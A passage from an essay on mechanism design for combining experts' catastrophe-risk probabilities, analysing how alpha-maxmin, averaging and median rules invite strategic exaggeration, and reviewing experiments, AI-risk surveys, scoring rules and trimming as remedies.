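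When α is one half, r is the midpoint of the hull. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (2021) explains why using a midpoint gives people a reason to lie. If a town puts a building halfway between its two outermost residents, the leftmost resident can bring the building closer by claiming to live further left.

For the panel of four, the honest midpoint is 10.05%. The expert who believes 20% wants r to be 20% and can get it by reporting 39.9%. The other three want to lower r toward their own beliefs, so one of them reports 0%, and the first expert responds by reporting 40%. She then has exactly the policy she wants, and the others can't lower r further because nobody can report less than 0%. These reports are an equilibrium with r at 20%, meaning that no expert would gain by changing only her own report.

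On the panel of five, the expert who believes 90% reports 100%, and at least one of the others reports 0%. The interval is therefore vacuous, and r is 50%. She wants r to be higher and the other four want it to be lower, but none of them can move it in the direction they want.

Yamamura (2011), in *On Coalitional Stability and Single-peakedness*, gives a general method for finding such results. It applies when each person can move the outcome smoothly and has one message that always pushes it as low as possible and another that always pushes it as high as possible. The outcome is then the median of everybody's favourite and a list of fixed numbers. To find each number, one supposes that some people push down as hard as they can while everyone else pushes up. Under alpha-maxmin, any split with people on both sides gives reports of 0% and 100%, and so gives r = α. The result is therefore

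r = the median of the lowest belief, α and the highest belief.

The table compares this with what honest reports would give.

| α | Four experts, honest | Four experts, strategic | Five experts, honest | Five experts, strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.1% | 20% | 22.6% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 10.05% | 20% | 45.05% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 15.0% | 20% | 67.5% | 75% |
| 1 (maxmin) | 20% | 20% | 90% | 90% |

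Strategic reporting makes no difference in the last row, as the argument for maxmin implies. In the other rows, a government that chose a low α to give the worst case little weight ends up with a more cautious policy than it intended. With four experts and α at 0.25, strategic reporting nearly quadruples r.

Other equilibria exist because of ties. If two of the four experts answered 100% and two answered 0%, r would be 50%, which is far more than any of them wants. Neither of the two at 100% could lower it alone, since the other's answer would keep the upper end at 100%. Nunez and Xefteris, in *Implementation via approval mechanisms*, point out that even the ordinary median has this weakness, because if everyone names the same number, no one person can change the result, however bad it is. Yamamura excludes such cases by requiring that no group of people could all gain by changing their messages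 together, which the two experts at 100% could do.

To keep the result alpha-maxmin gives when experts report strategically, a government could ask for their beliefs and announce that it will apply the formula above. The formula is one of Moulin's rules, with every phantom at α, so no expert could gain by misreporting. The policy would be the same, but the government would also learn the experts' true lowest and highest beliefs.

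The facility-location survey also describes a lottery that uses the lowest report with probability 1/4, the highest with probability 1/4 and the midpoint with probability 1/2. If the person with the lowest report exaggerates by a distance d, the lowest report moves d further from her true position and the midpoint moves d/2 closer to it. The midpoint is twice as likely to be used, so the two effects cancel, but only for people who care about average distance. In the graded safeguard problem an expert's loss grows with the square of the distance, so some exaggeration would still reduce her expected loss.

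### Averages are also open to exaggeration

A government might hope to avoid all this by averaging. Rausser, Simon and Zhao (2015), in *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games*, analyse people who each hold a piece of private information and report to a centre that averages the reports mechanically. All of them want the decision to reflect the average of the true information, but each also has a known bias, k, towards a higher or lower decision. If nothing limited the reports, each person's best report would be

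true information + n × k + the amount by which she expects the others to understate in total.

The bias is multiplied by n because each report has a weight of 1/n. Rausser and colleagues call the last term counter-exaggeration. Suppose two people are biased by 5 points in opposite directions. The one biased upward adds 10 points to her report. If she expects the other to subtract 10, she adds 20, and he then has reason to subtract 30. This stops only when they reach a limit on what they may report. In equilibrium, everyone except at most one person sometimes reaches such a limit, and the centre loses information because different beliefs then produce the same report.

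Probabilities have limits at 0% and 100%, so an average of them has an equilibrium. The geometric mean of odds averages the logarithms of the odds, which have no limits. By the same reasoning, experts with opposed aims could keep pushing their answers towards 0% and 100% without reaching an equilibrium, unless the survey capped those answers.

Experts who simply disagree will exaggerate too, without any bias of this sort. Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, show that if voters know one another's preferences, averaging has exactly one equilibrium outcome, and that most voters report one of the two extremes. With n equally weighted experts, the outcome is the median of their beliefs and the fractions 1/n, 2/n and so on up to (n − 1)/n. (Yamamura and Kawasaki (2013), in *Generalized average rules as stable Nash mechanisms to implement generalized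 median rules*, extend the analysis to a wider class of averaging rules.)

The average report is 20% for both panels. In the panel of four, the most worried expert reports 80% and the others report 0%, which makes the average equal to what she believes. In the panel of five, the fifth expert reports 100% and the other four report 0%. The expert who believes 20% has no reason to report more than 0%, because the fifth expert's answer alone brings the average to 20%.

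Averaging therefore encourages honest reporting no more than alpha-maxmin does, but it limits one expert's influence. If four experts report 0%, a fifth can raise the average to at most 20%, but she can raise the midpoint of the hull to 50% and its upper end to 100%. Because her influence is smaller under averaging, she has more reason to exaggerate. If an expert in a group of four wants the government to act on a probability of 20% and the other three report 0%, she must report 80% if the government uses the average, 40% if it uses the midpoint, and only 20% if it uses the upper end.

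Laraki and Varloot (2021), in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty*, look for rules that need no such guesswork. They consider events too remote or too disastrous for the organiser to reward accurate forecasters afterwards. Each expert gives probabilities for an ordered list of outcomes, such as the possible strengths of a volcanic eruption. The rule must ensure that, for any threshold on the list, no expert can lie to bring the group's probability of staying below it closer to her own.

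One rule that meets this requirement takes the median at each threshold. Another makes the group's probabilities proportional to the experts' weights when each expert is certain of a different outcome. With equal weights and a single event, the second rule combines the reports with the numbers 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1, then takes the median of them all. It gives 20% for both panels, the same result that averaging gives when experts report falsely, but here they can reach it with truthful reports.

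### More than one event

These methods rely on the outcomes lying along a line. *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2023) considers a group that must agree on one probability function covering several events. A rule for choosing that function is manipulable if someone can ever move the group's probability for some event towards her own by misreporting. The paper shows that when there are more events than a single one and its negation, every rule that respects unanimous opinions is either manipulable or a dictatorship.

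If no expert can manipulate the rule, the group's probability for an event can depend only on the reports for that event. By the earlier argument about sums, such a rule must be a linear pool if it respects unanimity. But an expert with some of the weight in a linear pool can move the result closer to her own probability by overstating or understating it, unless she has all the weight and the result already equals her probability.

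The theorem doesn't apply to the hull because the hull is a set of probability functions rather than a single one. If an expert's probability for an event is below the upper end of the hull's range, another expert's report sets that end and she can't lower it. Likewise, she can't raise the lower end if her probability is above it. So no expert can bring either end closer to her own view, however many events there are. The theorem applies again once the government chooses one function from the hull to act on.

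For example, suppose exactly one of three disasters will happen, and a government divides a budget between preparations for them. The result is worth twice the share spent on the disaster that happens, minus the sum of the squares of all three shares. A person expects the best result when the shares match her own probabilities. The least favourable point in the hull is the one closest to giving each disaster a probability of one third.

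| | First disaster | Second disaster | Third disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert's belief | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Second expert's belief | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Maxmin budget, both honest | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Maxmin budget if the first expert reports 50%, 30% and 20% | 38.5% | 26.2% | 35.4% |

The first expert's lie moves money away from the third disaster, which she thinks is getting far too much. She loses a little on the first and second, but her expected utility rises from 0.360 to 0.366. Lying helps her even though she shares the government's values and the government can divide the budget as finely as it likes, so the guarantee for a single event does not extend to three. Her false report is also less extreme than her real opinion, so a government can't protect itself just by looking for extreme answers.

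Dietrich and List suggest a partial solution for events that a group is willing to treat as independent. The group could take the median of its experts' probabilities for an AI catastrophe and the median for a pandemic, then multiply them to get the probability of both. No expert could then manipulate either median, though one could still manipulate the product.

They also stress that an expert who could manipulate the result may not do so. She has to know roughly what the others will say, work out which lie would help, and be willing to tell it. Lying may damage her reputation, and she may value giving her real opinion for its own sake. The first two requirements matter little for an expert who wants to raise the upper end of a hull, because a higher number can never lower it, whatever the others say.

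### Who sits on the panel

When the government uses maxmin over the hull, an expert who thinks the risk is small has little influence through her own report. She has more to gain by disputing who counts as an expert. In the graded safeguard problem, the government acts on 90% if the fifth expert is on the panel and on 20% if he isn't. By the estimate of the expert who believes 1%, removing him is worth about 38% of the loss from a catastrophe. If the government used an average of honest reports, removing him would be worth only about 2%.

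People who want stronger safeguards have the opposite interest. Adding a member can never lower the top of the hull, so they have reason to nominate anyone whose estimate is higher than the panel's current maximum, while a sceptic gains nothing by nominating other sceptics. A sceptic can keep the top down only by excluding people with high estimates, which is harder to defend in public than inviting them.

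The theorems on strategy-proof rules don't help decide who counts as an expert, because they assume the membership is already fixed. The law on community standards, which Miller's model represents, also has to define whose views count. In the United States, a person can claim that a statement harmed her reputation among a "substantial and respectable minority", while in the United Kingdom the harm must be in the eyes of the general community. A government that uses the hull needs a similar rule for choosing experts, and should ideally set it before anyone knows what the candidates will say.

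## Evidence on strategic reporting and designs that discourage it

In theory, experts often gain by exaggerating. Most evidence on whether people do so comes from forecasting contests and laboratory votes, and very little concerns catastrophes.

### Contests with one winner

Many forecasting contests score every entry but give a prize only to the best. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled a forecaster who earns money for accuracy but also wants to beat a rival. In their model, she should typically report a probability closer to 0 or 1 than the one she believes. This can make good forecasters look overconfident, although a decision-maker who knows how much they exaggerate can correct for it.

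Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two forecasters, one who thinks an event is 80% likely and one who thinks it is 90% likely. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she reports anything above 90%, she wins if it does happen, which she thinks is 80% likely. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball results, said afterwards that he had modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then looked for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. His account shows that winners sometimes think this way, but it does not show how many entrants do.

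Strategic reporting can change a hull greatly. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a contest between two forecasters over a single event. Suppose one knows that the event has a 10% chance, while the other knows nothing and believes 50%. In equilibrium, the first reports 0% and the second picks 0% or 100% at random. The informed forecaster wins 70% of the time. Honest reports would give a hull from 10% to 50%, but the equilibrium reports give the vacuous interval from 0% to 100% half the time and the single value 0% the other half.

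Monroe and colleagues prove that forecasters may misreport even in a contest that covers many events, contrary to a common assumption, and that they may shift their answers towards other forecasters' as well as away from them. If one forecaster knows much more than the rest, and the rest report roughly what they believe, she improves her chance of winning by moving her answers halfway towards theirs. Her expected score falls, but it also varies less, which protects her lead. However, two contestants stay roughly honest if each has a real chance of winning and is unsure enough about the other's answers.

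A survey on extinction offers no prize, but an expert who wants to be remembered for predicting a disaster, or for never believing the scare, has a reason to stand out similar to that of a contestant competing for one.

### Votes on an average or a median

Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2019), in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation*, put 135 students into groups of five that had to agree on a number from 1 to 100. Each student had an ideal number, which the whole group knew, and lost a point for every unit between that number and the result. Students could watch one another's votes and change their own for at least 20 seconds. Most played 80 rounds, always under the same rule. The table shows how far the results were, on average, from what fully strategic voting and honest voting would each have produced.

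| Rule | Distance from strategic result | Distance from honest result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.6 | 8.5 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest votes | 6.3 | 9.4 |
| Median | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Under the first two rules, most votes were at either end of the scale. Dropping the highest and lowest votes did little to discourage exaggeration, because each of the other three votes still affected the result. Under the median, honest and strategic voting lead to the same result, and the votes were much less extreme.

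*Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021) reports an experiment in which 120 people, in groups of five, voted on how to divide a budget among three projects. None of the 288 results under the mean matched what honest votes would have produced, compared with 13.5% under a rule that rescales the three medians to fit the budget. One dishonest vote can prevent a match, so the share of individual votes that were honest was probably higher. But many people whose votes could not change the median still voted dishonestly.

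Such votes could badly distort a hull, even though they don't distort a median. A government therefore can't make the extreme answers in a survey trustworthy just by promising to use the median. The experiments are also limited evidence about experts, because the participants were trying to satisfy preferences rather than report beliefs. Neither experiment tested a rule that uses only the lowest and highest answers.

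### Catastrophe estimates with and without names

No study appears to have tested whether people exaggerate their estimates of extinction risk to influence policy. The closest evidence is a comparison of anonymous and public answers. AI researchers' anonymous answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%, and the public estimates of twelve well-known people from 0% to 99.9%. Some people therefore give extreme answers even when their names are attached.

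Typical answers may differ more between anonymous surveys and public statements. The medians in the anonymised 2021 survey of AI safety researchers, 20% and 30%, were higher than most of the roughly 15 estimates already public at the time. People may give lower numbers in public to avoid sounding alarmist. In the online discussion of the survey, one researcher recalled feeling uneasy about answering 65% to similar questions, even in a survey that was probably anonymous, because they thought colleagues they respected would probably say 10%.

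But another anonymous survey from about the same time, with 75 respondents from an overlapping group of organisations, had a median of only 10%. Since both surveys were anonymous, anonymity can't explain the gap, but the mix of respondents may explain some of it. Of the people who named their employer, five of 27 in the first survey worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared with one of 43 in the other. The institute's staff gave a median answer of 70% to the first survey's second question.

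An experiment could separate these influences. A survey could tell a random half of its respondents that it will publish their names. It could also tell a random half that a government will act on the highest answer, and the rest that it will act on the median. If respondents in the "highest answer" group gave more answers near 100%, that would be direct evidence of strategic reporting. AI Impacts already randomizes its question wording, so this test would not be hard to add.

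### Paying for accuracy

A scoring rule pays an expert according to her report and what then happens. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *Preventing Arbitrage from Collusion When Eliciting Probabilities*, illustrate the idea with the quadratic rule. For a report of r, it pays

1 − (1 − r)² dollars if the event happens, and 1 − r² dollars if it does not.

A report of 60% earns 84 cents if the event happens and 64 cents if it doesn't. An expert who believes p but reports r expects to earn (r − p)² dollars less than if she reported p. Statisticians call a rule strictly proper if, as here, reporting her true belief always gives an expert higher expected earnings than any other report.

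The penalty may be too small to deter misreporting. An expert who believes 5% but reports 41% to make a government buy a safeguard gives up 13 cents of a possible dollar. If she cares about the safeguard, the government would have to offer much more to get an honest report.

The larger problem is that nobody can collect a payment after extinction, so only the payment for survival counts. If an expert believes the probability of extinction is p and reports r, the expected value of that payment is (1 − p)(1 − r²). This is highest when r is zero, so an expert who cared only about the money would report 0% whatever she believed.

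Paying in advance could solve this in principle. Suppose an expert believes the probability of extinction by an agreed date is p, and reports it as r. The government pays her 2r − r² immediately and takes back 2r if humanity still exists on that date. She expects to gain 2pr − r², which is highest when r equals p. But this works only if she values money on that date as much as money now. If she values it half as much, she does best by reporting 52.5% when she believes 5%, so her impatience would look like a belief that extinction is likely. The government would also have to collect the money decades later.

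Contests can also reward honesty, but Witkowski and colleagues prove that none can always make it strictly best without a random element. They propose a lottery in which better scores bring better odds. With two contestants, each one's chance of winning is 50% plus half the difference between her quadratic score and her rival's. In their example, the forecaster who said 90% wins with a probability of only 51.5% if the event happens. With many independent events, holding a lottery for each and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries almost always rewards the best forecaster. Extinction is a single event, so a contest about it could not average out the luck, and nobody would be left to award the prize if it happened.

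### Paying for agreement

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament paid people for predicting other forecasters' answers. The organisers had those answers as soon as the survey ended, so they didn't have to wait for the outcome. This method gives people a reason to think hard if they expect others to find the same evidence and weigh it the same way.

It also rewards agreement. An expert who believes the probability is 90% but expects the others' median to be 1% earns most by predicting 1%. If the survey records only that answer, the hull loses the dissent it is meant to preserve. A survey that also asks for her own belief can record the 90%, but the payment gives her no reason to report it honestly.

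Experts can also profit under ordinary scoring rules by talking to one another first and agreeing on a shared report. In an example from Freeman and colleagues, three people believe the chance of rain is 20%, 40% and 60%, respectively. If they report honestly, the quadratic rule pays them $1.84 in total if it rains and $2.44 if it doesn't. If all three report their average of 40%, they get $1.92 or $2.52, which is eight cents more either way. Every strictly proper scoring rule allows some group to gain this way. The scheme leaves the mean at 40% but shrinks the hull from a range of 20% to 60% to a single point.

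Freeman and colleagues offer two kinds of remedy, one of which is a strictly proper rule that prevents such schemes if all reports stay a minimum distance from 0 and 1. With five experts and reports between 10% and 90%, this rule may require payments of more than ten trillion dollars. Scaling the payments down leaves some panels with almost no incentive to be honest.

The other remedy is to pay everybody the score of the median report. No group can then guarantee itself more money by colluding, and no expert can expect to gain by lying. But an expert far from the median can't expect to lose much by lying either. In the panel of five, whose median is 5%, the expert who believes 20% could report 41% and the one who believes 90% could report 100%, and neither lie would change the payments. So this remedy protects the median but not the hull. Freeman and colleagues also suggest adding a larger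 payment for being on the right side of 50%. That would discourage lies that cross 50%, but not the two in this example.

### Asking for a range

An expert who is unsure of her own probability might prefer to report an interval. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) prove that if she doesn't know how the decision-maker will use the interval, no scoring rule can strictly reward her for reporting it honestly. In that case, any rule that never penalises honesty must give every report the same score.

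The reason is easiest to see with a vacuous interval. If an expert considers every probability from 0 to 1 possible, reporting "0 to 1" must score at least as high as any other report, whether or not the event happens. But an expert who is certain that the probability is 30% must expect to score at least as high by reporting 30% as by reporting "0 to 1". Both conditions can hold only if the two reports receive the same score in either case, and the same argument applies to every other report.

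The decision-maker can do slightly better by announcing her decision rule and giving the expert a share of her utility. This removes the expert's reason to lie, but may not provide a reason to be honest. Singh and colleagues prove that this problem arises with every rule that prefers one option to another whenever every probability in the expert's range favors it, including maxmin. For instance, if a government acts only on the highest probability, an expert whose range is 5% to 20% gets the same payment for reporting 1% to 20%.

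In their positive result, the decision-maker announces that she will draw the weights on the ends of the expert's range at random after hearing the report, and will base the expert's payment on the act that is best under those weights. If every probability has its own best act and any weights are possible, a false report of either end lowers the expected payment, so the expert does strictly best by reporting honestly.

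This would give an expert a reason to be careful about both ends of her range, even if the government later applied maxmin. But it assumes that she cares only about the payment and uses the announced weights to evaluate her own range. It also relies on paying a share of the outcome, which has the same problem with extinction as any other scoring rule.

### Allowing for dishonest experts

A government can choose a rule that tolerates some dishonesty instead of trying to make everyone honest. In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2025) consider experts who each say only "high" or "low". Up to k of the experts may be dishonest, and those experts may know the truth and coordinate their lies. The rule counts "high" as 1 and "low" as 0, drops the k lowest and k highest reports, and averages the rest. If six of ten experts say "high" and two may be dishonest, the rule drops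 two reports of each kind. Four of the remaining six are "high", so the average is 67%.

Guo and Kong measure error as the distance between this answer and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. They compare the rule's average error with that of someone who sees only the honest reports and knows how the experts' evidence is related. By this standard, no other rule does better in the worst case, as long as dishonest experts are not too common. If the two outcomes are equally likely and honest experts are right 80% of the time, their condition allows up to 37.5% of the panel to be dishonest.

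The guarantee is weaker for probabilities of catastrophe. With squared errors, the best rule depends on how common the event is and how accurate honest experts are. If neither is known, as with extinction, no rule does better than ignoring the reports and always answering 50%. Guo and Kong also find that a small dishonest group can do serious damage when experts can give more detailed answers than "high" or "low".

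### Protecting the lowest and highest reports

A design that protects the hull from strategic reporting has to work on nearly every expert. Suppose payments reduce the share of experts who would exaggerate from 10% to 1%. That would remove most of the distortion from the mean probability, but a panel of 100 would still have a 63% chance of including at least one person who exaggerates.

Dropping the k lowest and k highest reports before forming the hull gives some protection against strategic reporting without any payments. If at most k experts lie, they can't stretch the interval beyond the range of honest reports. At least one of the k + 1 highest reports must be honest, so the new upper end can't be above the highest honest report. The same argument applies to the lower end.

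Experts can still change a decision by misreporting. With k equal to one, a maxmin government drops the 90% report from the panel of five, which leaves an interval from 1% to 20%, and it declines the safeguard that costs 20% of the loss from a catastrophe. If the expert who believes 20% reports 41% instead, the government acts on 41% and buys the safeguard. If every expert is honest, dropping the 90% report removes a sincere opinion that would have changed the decision.

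Payment schemes are more useful for related questions that will be answered within a few years, such as whether an AI system will pass a particular safety test. An organiser could then compare the predictions of the experts with the lowest and highest extinction estimates, and ask them to explain any differences. Accurate predictions would give the organiser something to check an expert's extinction estimate against, though they would not prove that the estimate was honest.
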